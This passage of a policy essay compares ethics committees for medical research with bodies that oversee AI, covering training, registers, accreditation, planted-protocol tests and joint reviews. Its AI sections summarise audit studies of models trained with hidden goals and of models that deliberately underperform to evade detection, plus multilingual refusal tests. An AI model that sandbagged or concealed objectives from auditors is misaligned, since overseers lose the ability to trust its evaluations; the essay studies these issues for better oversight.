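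The Fogarty center survived an attempt to close it in the 2026 budget and received $95 million that year. The administration's 2027 request would again eliminate its funding, according to KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2027 President's Budget Request*.

### Can trained members spot a flawed study?

In 2010, Barchi and colleagues ran one of the few randomised trials of ethics training, in Botswana. They enrolled 71 people, including university staff, researchers and committee members. Everyone attended a two-day seminar and had online lessons to complete. Half also received one case a week by e-mail for six weeks, and teachers commented on their answers.

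Only 41 people returned for the second seminar and the final test. Their average score on 40 questions rose from 28.0 to 30.3. People who were sent the weekly cases did no better than the others. Those who completed all six cases answered about three more questions correctly, after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. But they had chosen to do the work, so the cases may have taught them something, or these participants may have been more diligent.

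The final test also included five imaginary studies, each with a list of possible ethical problems. The average trainee found 9.3 of the 15 real problems (62%), but also picked about four of the 14 false ones. Real review is harder because committee members have no list to choose from. Trainees did no such exercise at the start, so the trial cannot show whether the course improved this skill.

A second reader would catch some of what the first one missed. If two members each independently miss 38% of problems, both will miss only about 14%. In practice both will probably miss more than that, since some problems are hard for everybody to spot and members who took the same course may overlook the same ones.

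A newer course in Nepal, which gave two days of teaching to 161 members of 11 committees, raised average knowledge only slightly. *Effectiveness of a structured teaching program for the improvement of knowledge* (Ghimire, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average score rose from 18.2 to 20.6 out of 30. The share of members with "good knowledge" rose from 21% to 48%, because "good" meant scoring more than 70%, or 21 out of 30, and a small gain carried many members over that threshold. The average score was still below it after the course.

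The members took the second test as soon as the teaching ended, so nobody knows how much they remembered a month later. They improved most on facts and rules. For example, the share who knew that researchers must take a course in good clinical practice before running a clinical study rose from 8% to 90%. But correct answers fell from 62% to 55% on whether most regulations require a committee's approval even for minimal-risk research. Ghimire and colleagues suggest that members were revising their earlier understanding, but the course may also have confused them.

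### Laws, funders and journals

A European-funded project helped Rwanda replace the weak legal basis of its national ethics committee with a law, which can outlast the project. Until 2021, the committee operated under ministerial instructions, which did not fit the country's constitution. The project helped the committee consult on the new law, which parliament passed that year, and ministerial orders on the committee's procedures followed in 2023. This account comes from EDCTP, which funded the project, and includes no figures on whether the committee has since reviewed more studies or reviewed them better.

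In Cameroon, another EDCTP project helped increase the number of regions with an ethics committee from two of the country's ten to six. This result is easier to interpret than a new law, because researchers in four more regions now have a committee nearby, but it doesn't show how good those committees are.

Nigeria tightened its rules after the scandal over Pfizer's trial, and India did so after the one over the HPV vaccine project. Nigeria's national code of 2007 requires committees to register with a national committee, which gained a firmer legal basis in 2014. India has required committees to register before approving drug trials since 2013, and its 2019 rules also require each committee to have at least seven members, half of them from outside the institution. A public register lets a sponsor or regulator check that a committee exists, and such a check would have exposed the false approval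 letter in Kano.

A register of committees is useful only if somebody checks the entries. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told the US Congress that investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had invented a committee with fictitious officials and a mailbox for an address. The US health department listed this committee in its online directory. The investigators then advertised "Fast Approval!", and a real company sent them a protocol involving invasive surgery, while five more made enquiries. Department officials told the GAO that they did not check whether the information on registration forms was true.

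Iran's rules on research ethics are better than its practice. *An evaluation of university research ethics oversight in Islamic Republic of Iran* (Momeni, Yazdizadeh and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 18 committees of Tehran University of Medical Sciences, which together review up to 4,000 proposals a year. The country fully met 12 of the 14 legal standards in WHO's assessment tool. National guidelines also require committees to monitor the studies they approve, but few of the 18 did so. The reasons included missing procedures, too little training, limited resources and conflicts of interest. A stricter law would not have removed any of these obstacles without funding and enforcement.

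Foreign funders can create demand for review where the law does not. Two of the 12 committees in the 2004 survey existed because an international partner had required one, and five reviewed research only when a funder asked them to. Kass and colleagues thought that some of the committees founded to satisfy outsiders had become conscientious. But where only foreign funders ask for review, a local study without a foreign sponsor may not be reviewed.

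Journals can close part of that gap, because local researchers also want to publish. Many journals now refuse studies on people that lack a committee's approval. A French case shows how easily researchers can appear to meet this requirement. *Raising concerns on questionable ethics approvals* examined 456 studies from a research hospital in Marseille and found the same approval number on 248 of them, although the studies differed in subjects, samples and countries. *Follow-up investigation of ethics approvals and regulatory compliance* later raised that count to 258. Editors could ask for the approval letter and compare it with the study, but this would not stop every abuse, since the follow-up also found a document that somebody appeared to have altered.

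### Accreditation and scores

Accreditation bodies inspect committees and certify those that meet a standard. SIDCER, the Strategic Initiative for Developing Capacity in Ethical Review, runs a voluntary scheme. *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working* (Coleman and Bouësseau, 2008) reports that by 2008 SIDCER had recognised committees in China, the Philippines, South Korea, Thailand and Taiwan. To earn recognition, a committee needs suitable members, proper management, timely reviews that follow its procedures, clear communication with researchers and good records. A committee could meet all these criteria and still approve a dangerous trial.

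The largest voluntary accreditation scheme, based in the United States, takes 12 to 18 months and includes a visit of two to four days in which inspectors interview dozens of people. Few poor institutions could afford this. New Zealand gives accreditation more force, because people injured in a study may lose their right to no-fault compensation if no accredited committee approved the study. This encourages participants to ask about approval, but it also penalizes injured people for the researcher's failure to get it.

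Self-assessment is much cheaper. For *Evaluating research ethics committees in Vietnam and Laos*, Sattah, D'Anniballe and colleagues (2024) sent a questionnaire to 19 committees, 17 of them in Vietnam, and one member of each committee filled it in. The average score was 165.3 out of 200. Committees scored highest on which parts of a protocol they examine, with 95.6% of the available points, and lowest on resources, with 65.5%.

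The high score on protocol review is weak evidence of good review. A committee earns the points by reporting that it considers risks, benefits and confidentiality, whether or not it notices problems with them. The low score on resources is more believable, since a member has little reason to invent a shortage and can easily say whether there is a budget. Only five of the 19 committees had a budget. Those five averaged 182.8 points, compared with 159.1 for the rest. The resources section was worth only 16 points, so the points for having a budget cannot explain the whole gap of nearly 24. Money may have helped these committees do other things better, or well-run hospitals may be more likely to have good committees and to fund them.

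Outside assessors tend to be less generous. Momeni and colleagues examined the committees in Tehran by interviewing researchers as well as committee staff and asking for minutes and conflict-of-interest forms. All 18 committees fully met only eight of the 26 standards, and none had a working system for checking its own performance. The assessors were not part of the committees, but they worked at the same university.

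Scores can also show where a whole region needs help. The Pan American Health Organization devised indicators for national systems, and *Research ethics systems in Latin America and the Caribbean* applied them to 22 countries. Most had laws on research with people and a national body to oversee committees. The countries had made less progress on ethics training and on registering clinical trials, and most had no adequate policy for speeding up review in an emergency. A donor could use these results to avoid paying for a model law in a country that already has one.

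### Do the scores measure protection?

Coleman and Bouësseau object that audits and accreditation mostly measure structure and procedure. Minutes can show that members discussed a study's risks, but not that they identified the right ones. A consent form can contain everything the rules require and still leave participants confused. Inspectors who concentrate on documents may make matters worse by leading committees to spend more time on them.

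Procedures do matter, especially where there were none before. Coleman and Bouësseau accept that almost any review system will help in a country that lacks one, since researchers must at least write a protocol and record how they obtained consent. The objection applies mainly to committees that already have members, forms and minutes, because a higher score on the same indicators is then little evidence that they protect anybody.

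They propose asking whether review helps people understand a study's risks, whether it leads some to decide not to join, and whether it changes how those who join are treated. They also propose asking whether review makes research less risky or more useful to the community, and whether researchers follow the committee's instructions. For example, a committee that has approved a trial in which half the patients receive a placebo could ask 100 participants whether they might be getting the placebo. If 40 answer no, then however good the consent form is, those 40 did not give informed consent.

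Some of these outcomes are hard to interpret. If injuries increase after a country sets up a committee, the committee may be failing, or researchers may have begun to study more serious diseases. Checking whether researchers follow instructions is easier. Coleman and Bouësseau suggest sending actors to pose as prospective participants and see whether researchers explain the study or just hand them a form to sign. This would cost far less than an 18-month accreditation.

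Coleman later helped to develop WHO's assessment tool. Coleman, Khadem and colleagues (2025) explain in *A World Health Organization tool for assessing research ethics oversight systems* that the tool's 48 indicators were meant to balance structure, procedure and outcomes. Assessors look at practice as well as policy. For example, they find out how often a committee has invited outside experts and whether it collects feedback from participants. But most of the indicators concern rules, resources and procedures, which are much easier to check than what happened to participants.

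### Planting a flawed protocol

The best-known outcome test of ethics committees is the GAO's fake surgical trial, which one of three commercial boards approved. The investigators designed the trial's device to match several of the US drug regulator's examples of significant risk. They falsely told the approving board that the regulator had cleared the device for sale. The board did not check this claim, although the regulator's public database listed no such clearance. The board's minutes describe the trial as "probably very safe", and its members approved it unanimously.

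The other two boards asked questions that the investigators could not answer. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol, and the second asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would mark incisions. A member of the second board called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". All three boards might have scored similarly in an audit of membership and paperwork.

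ProPublica identified the board that approved the trial as Coast IRB. Coast said it had relied on its members' professional credentials to protect the system. Within weeks, it announced that it would close once other boards had taken over its studies, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. This was the quickest effect of any remedy in this section, but the board closed rather than improved.

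Three boards are too few to judge a system by, and the investigators had picked ones with relatively light paperwork. One planted protocol is also too few to judge a board by. A committee that catches only half of all serious flaws has a one in eight chance of catching three out of three, but less than a one in a thousand chance of catching ten out of ten. The test should also include sound protocols, because a committee could catch every flaw by rejecting everything.

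Ten planted protocols would add little work for a committee that reviews 600 a year, but they would double the work of one that reviews ten. For small committees, a national authority could send one flawed protocol to each of 100 committees and publish only the overall result. That would show how well the system works without claiming to rank individual committees. The authority should warn committees that tests will happen at some point in the year, since most committees rely on volunteers, who may resent being tested without notice.

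The United States has still not adopted such tests. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports that neither of the two federal agencies that inspect about 2,300 American boards had assessed how well the boards protect people. One agency aimed to make three or four routine inspections a year, and at four a year it would need 575 years to visit every board once. The GAO recommended that the agencies examine ways to measure effectiveness and mentioned mock protocols as one possibility. The agencies met with experts in 2023 and 2024. The GAO then marked the recommendation as implemented, although the health department had not introduced any new measure.

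### Software and AI assistants

Software has a good record of speeding up approval. In Uganda, EDCTP paid to further develop a national online system and to train members of 26 committees to use it. Researchers submitted 6,000 applications, and committees approved 2,500 online. EDCTP says the system halved the time to approval and cut paperwork by more than 95%. Faster approval doesn't in itself protect participants better, but it could free staff to follow up on approved studies if their managers let them use the time that way. In Tehran, a shared electronic system also helped make procedures more consistent across the 18 committees.

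Software needs an owner after the grant ends. RHInnO Ethics, the review system COHRED developed, now belongs to an African non-profit led by a graduate of the South African master's programme. Training and software supported each other in this case, because the programme had trained someone who could run the system.

AI assistants could go further by commenting on the protocol itself. EthicAlly, a prototype from 2025, uses a language model to help researchers in the social sciences and humanities find ethical problems in their plans before they apply to a committee. It is meant to support human reviewers, not replace them. A program like this could probably catch obvious omissions, such as the missing details about anonymity and funding that the Kyrgyz committee often failed to question, but judging whether a risk is worth taking is a different skill.

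Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested that kind of judgement by giving AI models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would match at least 60% of the labels about 4% of the time, so even the best model may have been only slightly better than chance.

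Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reports a November 2026 rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With only 92 pairs, small differences between models mean little, but all of these scores are well below the human one. Recent models are much stronger at mathematics and programming than their predecessors, but that may not make them better judges of proposals.

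The test assessed research quality, not patient safety, so it is only indirect evidence on ethics review. Still, a committee that is short of expertise should be cautious. Members who already defer to the one scientist in the room may also defer to a fluent program, and they are the least able to notice its mistakes. Planted protocols could be used to test the assistant before a committee adopts it, and to check whether members do better with it than without it.

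### Remedies for AI oversight bodies

Training suits officials in countries that import AI, because they often lack the specialist knowledge they need. The Fogarty experience suggests sending a few people for months rather than many people for two days, and giving them a post and a budget to return to. A secondment to a government testing institute would let an official work on real evaluations. Kenya has taken part in joint tests with other members of the international network of AI safety institutes, including tests of how models behave in Kiswahili. Losing trained staff is likely to be an even bigger problem than in Botswana, because AI companies can pay far more than a ministry. A government could require officials to return for a fixed period, but it would also have to give them work that makes them want to stay.

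The UK's AI Security Institute needs legal power more than training. A law would protect it better than voluntary agreements if a company changed its mind. But the committees in Tehran show that a body can have a legal duty and not carry it out. The European Commission now has the power to demand access to models, so it would be useful to know each year how often it used that power, how long companies took to comply and what changed as a result.

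Published ratings of AI organisations mostly cover the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, gives developers letter grades in its AI Safety Index. A similar index for the overseers could cover who appoints and pays them, how much time they get with a model and whether they can publish without the developer's consent. It would have the flaw that Coleman and Bouësseau identified, so it should also include what the overseers missed. Suppose an institute finds 12 serious weaknesses before a model's release, and outsiders find eight more in the next six months. The institute caught 12 of the 20 known weaknesses, or 60%. Some of the eight may have appeared only because the developer changed the model, so someone would have to check that the model already had them when the institute tested it.

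Researchers have begun to test AI auditors by planting faults in models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a team at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four other teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, while the team that failed could only send it questions and read the answers. One failure is weak evidence that this access is too limited, but outside evaluators often have no more than that.

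The British institute has tested its own methods in a similar way. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed worse than they could, and another team could not reliably tell which ones these were. Extra training brought out the hidden abilities but sometimes also improved the models that had not been underperforming, so it could lead to false accusations. The result was embarrassing but useful, because it showed the institute which of its methods not to trust.

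These exercises tested methods more than organisations, but a regulator could use the same design to choose evaluators. For example, before the European Commission appoints outside experts to examine a model, it could give each candidate ten models, some with a planted fault, and the same access and time that a real evaluation would allow. If an evaluator found few of the faults with three weeks of outside access but most of them with fuller access, the Commission would also have good evidence of how much access to demand from developers.

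## Does it help when several committees share or repeat a review?

A country that lacks the expertise to judge a study can get help from abroad. Double review adds a second opinion by having a committee in the sponsor's country and one in the host country each examine the protocol, and the study needs both approvals. In reliance, one body saves work by using another's review in place of all or part of its own. In joint review, several countries discuss the protocol together before each decides whether to accept it. This is meant to provide other opinions while also saving some work.

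### What a foreign committee can miss

The usual argument for double review is that a committee in a rich country doesn't know the place where the study will happen. Laman, Pomat and colleagues (2013), in *Ethical challenges in integrating patient-care with clinical research in a resource-limited setting*, make this argument from Papua New Guinea, where they worked at the national medical research institute. They write that foreign committees rarely understand local culture or practical conditions, and have no experience of field research in such settings. Researchers there, for example, need a community's consent before they ask any individual. Some provincial hospitals could not routinely offer a full blood count, so patients might join a study to get better care. A committee in Boston could easily see the same blood test as a minor inconvenience to participants.

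Laman and colleagues argue from experience and don't count what foreign committees missed. Rahimzadeh, Ambe and de Vries (2023), in *Enhancing Reciprocity, Equity and Quality of Ethics Review for Multisite Research*, cite sceptics who see too little evidence that local knowledge improves review, or that only a local committee can supply it. Local committee members are often professionals who may not know much about village life either.

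Evidence from a COVID-19 trial partly supports the sceptics. In *Approval delays in multi-country COVID-19 trials*, Winters and Schilling (2025) followed COPCOV, an Oxford-sponsored trial that tested whether two old malaria drugs could prevent the disease. Very few committees raised a point specific to their own population. Schilling belongs to the research unit that ran the trial, so this is partly an applicant's complaint. The committees may also have had few local concerns to raise because the drugs were already so widely used.

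Host and sponsor committees sometimes disagree, but it is hard to say how often. Kass and colleagues cite two case reports of disagreements and an international survey that found differences between host-country and sponsor-country reviews, but they give no rate. *Global Health Perspectives on Race in Research* describes an HIV project that used one protocol at 11 sites, and the committees reviewing it assessed its risks and benefits differently. Agreement doesn't prove that a study is good, though. American and Thai committees both approved placebo-controlled trials of the kind at issue in the zidovudine dispute, and Danish and Guinean committees both approved the hepatitis B trial that Guinea-Bissau's government refused.

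### Three committees and one flawed protocol

Suppose three committees independently review a flawed protocol, and each has a 60% chance of approving it. If the sponsor needs only one approval, the protocol is blocked only when all three refuse. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so the protocol gets through 93.6% of the time. If all three must approve, it gets through 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%, of the time. Whether these committees are a weak barrier or a fairly strong one therefore depends on whether a single refusal is final.

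Requiring three approvals also blocks good research. If each committee passes a sound protocol 90% of the time, all three will pass it only 73% of the time.

Real committees are not independent. They may defer to one another, especially when the first to decide is a famous university or a large country's regulator. Suppose the other two copy the first committee's decision half the time and judge for themselves otherwise. The sponsor's chances change as follows:

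| | Independent | Copying half the time | Always copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approval is enough | 93.6% | 76.8% | 60% |
| All three must approve | 21.6% | 40.8% | 60% |

With complete deference, three approvals are worth no more than one, although the file contains three letters.

Committees that don't know each other's decisions can still make the same mistake, because they read the same documents. Suppose half of all flawed protocols have an obvious fault, which each committee passes 30% of the time, and the other half have a fault that the sponsor's papers obscure, which each passes 90% of the time. Each committee still passes 60% of flawed protocols on average. But all three would pass 2.7% of the protocols with obvious faults and 72.9% of those with obscure ones, or 37.8% overall. A fourth committee reading the same papers would catch few of the obscure faults. Getting the original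 data or asking someone who has worked with the drug would be more useful.

In the COPCOV trial, an error spread from one review to another. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a paper linking one of the trial's drugs to heart damage, then retracted it in June because the data were false. Winters and Schilling found that at least 15 ethics committees or regulators raised safety concerns that cited the paper or asked for heart tests because of the supposed danger. Authorities in Laos and Vietnam cited the concerns of the British regulator, which had suspended the trial. These mistakes led to delay and refusal rather than approval. Still, several cautious answers looked like independent evidence even though they had much the same source.

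### Taking a rejected protocol elsewhere

The first row of the table also applies to "IRB shopping", in which a sponsor applies to one committee after another until one approves the study. If the committees decide independently, the sponsor's chance of approval rises from 60% after one attempt to 84% after two and 93.6% after three. Kass and colleagues give no figures for how often sponsors do this.

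Resubmitting a rejected protocol to another committee can be legitimate, because the researchers may have fixed the fault or the first committee may have been wrong. The new committee needs to know why the protocol was resubmitted, so applicants should have to disclose earlier rejections and the reasons for them. Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommend making earlier decisions on a protocol available to the other committees involved, and keeping an international register of committees. Members who read an earlier rejection may simply copy it, but they could write down their own view before reading it.

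Double review prevents a sponsor from shopping for an approval only if both committees have a veto. If the sponsor can replace a committee that refuses, it can keep looking for one that approves, however many countries are involved.

### How the African Vaccine Regulatory Forum works

In 2006, after a survey found weak oversight of vaccine trials in Africa, WHO set up the African Vaccine Regulatory Forum (AVAREF), a network of national drug regulators and ethics committees. Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe its joint reviews and say they knew of no other working cross-border system of its kind. The sponsor first agrees to rules on procedure, openness and communication, and the countries' representatives must consider the product valuable for public health in Africa. The representatives then meet with outside experts and a neutral moderator, and assess the trial using common forms and criteria.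 They reach a joint decision, which the countries' health authorities recognise, but each local committee can still opt out.

During the West African Ebola epidemic, regulators and ethics committees from Ghana, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda met to go over Janssen's plans to test an Ebola vaccine. *Implementation of accelerated research*, an account of the Ugandan part of the trial, describes the two-day meeting, held in Arusha, Tanzania, in February 2015. Janssen presented the protocols and answered questions, including some from the FDA, and the research sites showed that they were ready. The regulators then made recommendations and promised to decide by a set time. Janssen amended the protocols, and each country still carried out its own ethics and regulatory review.

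Akanmori, Mukanga and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of The African Vaccine Regulatory Forum (AVAREF)*, report how long the Ebola reviews took:

- Joint reviews, covering several countries, took one to three months.
- Countries that reviewed small early trials alone took two to three weeks.
- Guinea reviewed a large trial in two weeks with the help of outside experts.

Akanmori and colleagues, who worked for WHO, say these times were shorter than usual for vaccine trials in the region, but they don't give the usual time, so the saving cannot be calculated. Sierra Leone's regulator normally took 60 days, according to *Regulating clinical trials in a resource-limited setting*. If Guinea's normal time was similar, outside help saved it about six weeks, though the emergency itself probably made everyone work faster. In at least one case, apparently Ghana's, the joint review took so long that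 the vaccine expired before approval and the sponsor withdrew the application.

At the meetings, ethics committees and regulators also discovered that they were asking the same questions, and WHO could help them divide the work. Joint review helped less with monitoring. Only one country inspected its sites before the trial began, and the planned training for inspectors never took place.

### Why joint review often takes longer than promised

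During the COVID-19 pandemic, AVAREF set a target of ten working days for reviews. Rahimzadeh and colleagues report that 14 countries took part in the first joint review and that 12 of them decided in less than 25 days. Winters and Schilling say that this review was for a trial of existing drugs, not a vaccine, and that no country met the target. COPCOV's applications through AVAREF took at least 50 calendar days.

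AVAREF blamed ethics committees and some regulators for delays in the first review. Some countries raised new questions outside the joint process and sometimes ignored answers that the sponsor had already given. AVAREF cannot force committees and regulators to let their representatives decide at the meeting. A member of its secretariat told Winters and Schilling that they often did not, and that they remained "fiercely independent".

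Joint assessment of medicines in East Africa has had the same difficulty, although it concerns whether a company may sell a drug, not test it. *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* reports that joint assessment took a median of 372 days, including 170 in which companies were answering questions. Countries were then supposed to approve the drug within three months, but some took more than a year. Many companies concluded that applying to each country separately was quicker.

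Countries have good reason to keep a veto, since they will have to deal with the injured if a trial goes wrong. But they could send someone with authority to decide to the shared review, and allow new questions afterwards only if new evidence appears.

### What repeated review costs

COPCOV's researchers submitted their protocol to 41 ethics committees and 14 regulators in 21 countries. The median country took 104 days to reach a first decision. Countries with an expedited procedure took 91 days, and those without one took 122. One regulator required at least 63 documents. Only Britain and Thailand approved the trial in time for the first waves of infection. The researchers had hoped to recruit 40,000 people but recruited fewer than 5,000, partly because of the retracted paper and the arrival of vaccines.

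Much of this work was duplication, since different bodies made many of the same comments. Many countries also made researchers wait for the ethics committee's answer before applying to the regulator. If each review takes 50 days, applying to both at once saves 50 days without removing either.

Relying on another body's review can save more staff time. During the Ebola epidemic, Sierra Leone's regulator signed an agreement with the FDA and used it for applications to test a vaccine and the antibody treatment ZMapp, so that its few staff could focus on other work. Ethics committees could do something similar through mutual recognition, in which one committee does the full review and the others decide whether to accept it.

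Rahimzadeh discussed that idea with 12 people who served on committees in several regions. They worried that it would shut out local views, and several did not trust sponsors from rich countries. Legal obstacles came up in Brazil, Nigeria and Ghana. Rahimzadeh and colleagues concluded that such a system was premature. In a less drastic version, which *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India* calls designated review, one site's committee does the main review and the others check only local ethical and social questions.

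The long-term danger is that a weak state stops building its own expertise. Members who only countersign foreign decisions get no practice in finding faults, and a finance ministry may ask why it should pay them. This is plausible, but the Ebola trials provide some evidence that shared review can build expertise. Participants in *Regulator experiences of trials during Ebola epidemics* said that committees gained experience in reviewing protocols, and that cooperation between countries helped regulators improve their skills. Those committees took part in the reviews, though, and working beside an FDA reviewer for two days probably teaches more than receiving the FDA's decision by letter.

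### Joint tests of AI models

Government AI institutes have begun to test models together. Their network includes Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name in late 2025 and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the network's three published joint tests, dated November 2024 to July 2025, and found no later ones.

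For the second test, Singapore's institute led a study of whether models refuse harmful requests equally well in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on topics such as crime, privacy and copyright. Singapore ran the prompts on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another model then judged the answers, and people who knew each language checked its judgements.

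The human checks were useful because the automated judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Its most common mistake was to accept answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. In Kiswahili, it also sometimes failed to recognise a plain apology and refusal.

Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese on slightly different computer set-ups. This could reveal a technical fault in Singapore's set-up, but not a badly chosen prompt, because all the institutes used the same prompts. Committees that all read the same sponsor's documents are in a similar position.

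Kenya did more in the third test, which examined AI agents, and wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. But there is no published case of Kenya running the models itself, and others designed the scoring. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues argue that Kenya was contributing to evaluations without controlling them. Canada did not run the models either, so poverty is not the only possible explanation. Both countries may have chosen their roles.

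AVAREF's members meet to discuss a trial that each must then allow or forbid. The AI institutes were mainly trying to improve their methods. They did not say in their language report which model had which score, so a health ministry could not have used it even to choose between the two models.

### Relying on another country's evaluation

A small state could still sign an agreement with a larger institute, as Sierra Leone did with the FDA. Shared methods would make such agreements easier. In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide explains how to choose tests, get a model to perform at its best and check automated scores against human judgements. It does not cover how to interpret the results, test agents or attack a model's safeguards. Two countries could therefore follow the guide, get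 the same score and still disagree about whether the model was safe enough to use.

A government that relies on another country's evaluation may also see only part of the evidence. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold sensitive details, such as test questions about biological weapons, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Withholding them is sensible because they could help an attacker, but the government relying on the result needs a confidential way to question the evaluators.

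It should also remember whom those people work for. In February 2026, the US institute said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026). That is legitimate, but an importing country's interests may differ when the model comes from an American company. A second evaluation from, say, Singapore would be a useful check if Singapore used different tests and did not see the American result first.

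Regional bodies could give small states more influence. The EU's AI Office already acts for 27 countries and has legal powers over developers that most of them could not use effectively alone. South-East Asian governments agreed in 2025 to create a regional AI safety network, and the African Union called for cooperation among its members in its 2024 AI strategy. An African body modelled on AVAREF could question a developer once on behalf of many countries. It would need its own computing power and a lasting right to use the models, because Adan and colleagues found that none of the 12 African evaluation projects they studied had secure resources beyond the project itself.

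### What a small state must still judge for itself

A country does not need to repeat every test. A model that can help someone design a dangerous virus can do so in Nairobi as well as in London, and few governments have the specialists to check. But the safeguards that stop it from helping may depend on the language used. In Singapore's study, at least one of the two models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the Kiswahili prompts designed to trick it. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better, but testing them in English would not show whether they do.

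Laws also differ between countries. One prompt in that study tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. A foreign evaluator could make a more serious mistake about who may see a patient's HIV status or what a lender may ask a customer.

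The state must also decide how it will use the system and who will deal with mistakes. A tool that is safe in a hospital with a specialist on site may be dangerous in a clinic a day's journey from the nearest specialist. No foreign institute can tell a ministry whether its district officers will answer complaints, or how much risk its citizens should accept for faster treatment.

Some of this local work takes fairly little time. The full set in Singapore's study had 699 prompts, so testing two models produced 1,398 answers in each language. At two minutes an answer, one person could check one language in about 47 hours. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, so it would be better to have three people read every answer, which would take about 140 hours in total. A small ministry could manage that even if it had to rely on a foreign institute for everything else.

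## Where does the comparison with advanced AI break down?

Some researchers think AI should have its own ethics committees and have designed them. One university has run a version since 2020. But the committee model has to fit AI well enough, and a medical study differs from an AI system in ways that change what an overseer can do.

### Committees designed for AI

Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, thought the best model for reviewing AI research was the biosafety committee, which reviews laboratory work with altered genes and dangerous organisms. Biosafety committees sort organisms into four risk groups and examine the most dangerous ones most closely. In Jordan's version, a game that adapts to its player is in the lowest group. Software that helps doctors diagnose patients is one group higher, because doctors who rely on it may lose their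 skill. The top group is for superintelligent systems that could escape human control. A national committee would join the local one in reviewing the two riskiest groups, and a public register would list all projects.

Sorting AI this way is harder than sorting germs. Biologists know how dangerous a virus is from the people it has infected, but a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. Jordan also warned that review boards have a history of rigid procedures, too few resources and capture by powerful interests.

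Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review applies to researchers who want a grant from the university's AI institute. They must describe how their project could harm society and how they will reduce that harm. The institute picks the proposals it would like to fund, and at least two panel members from different fields then read each one. The institute withholds the money until the review is complete.

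Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year. The panel reviewed 41 proposals, asked the researchers behind 16 of them to answer its concerns, and then supported all 41. It could recommend against a grant, but the institute made the final decision. One team planned a sensor to detect stress at work and had promised only to take privacy seriously. After the panel asked for specifics, the team agreed to explain the sensor's privacy protections in every paper about it. That may influence other engineers, but it would not stop an employer from using a similar sensor without the protections.

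In a survey of 23 of the 35 smaller projects, 58% of the researchers said the review had influenced their project's design. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. Only four of the 16 people interviewed could name a concrete change, though six others said it was too early to tell. In 26 of the 35 projects, the panel raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned. This is better evidence than the survey because it does not depend on the researchers' opinion of the panel.

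The scheme has since grown. Stanford HAI (2024), the AI institute, told the US National Science Foundation that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. The most common concerns were bias, in 80% of the institute's projects, and deliberate misuse, in 61%. One team wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic and realised that somebody could use the program to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards, and the case led it to develop its own guidance on misuse of AI in biomedicine. An ordinary ethics committee might never have seen the project, because it had no human participants. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still required the statement for proposals due in August 2026.

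Those grants were worth up to $75,000 each. The panel has influence because researchers need the money, but a frontier developer does not need a grant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require a review before granting something else, such as permission to hire. Computing power would probably work better, because nobody can train a large model without it. But a board that controlled access to computing power would still belong to the company, like the boards discussed earlier.

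*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI ethics fails because nobody has the authority to say no. It calls for universities and funders to set up bodies that can veto military or surveillance uses of AI research, and cites American review boards as proof that a veto works. In the paper's mathematical model, responsibility weakens as more organisations handle a piece of research. With six organisations and a 95% chance of coordination at each of the five steps between them, the enforceable share of responsibility is about 13% (0.95⁵ ÷ 6) without a veto and 100% with one.

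But the 100% figure is an assumption. Some committees with a veto approve studies without reading them. Sahoo and colleagues say that review boards have "demonstrably" reduced harm, since abuses like Tuskegee are now rare, but laws and public attitudes also changed over the same period. They acknowledge that review boards have no authority over harm to people outside a study or over later uses of its findings. Much of the danger from AI falls into these two categories.

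### Trials have a site and a list of participants

If the hepatitis B trial in Guinea-Bissau had gone ahead, its mistakes would have directly affected about 14,000 babies, and the researchers would have known who they were. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. A fault that seriously harmed one user in a million each week would probably not show up in a test on 14,000 people, but after release it would harm 800 people a week.

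Releasing a model is therefore more like putting a drug on sale than like starting a trial. The case for monitoring after approval is stronger for AI, because testing beforehand will miss more of the harm. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that even in medicine, advance approval has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers, and that someone should also review studies afterwards.

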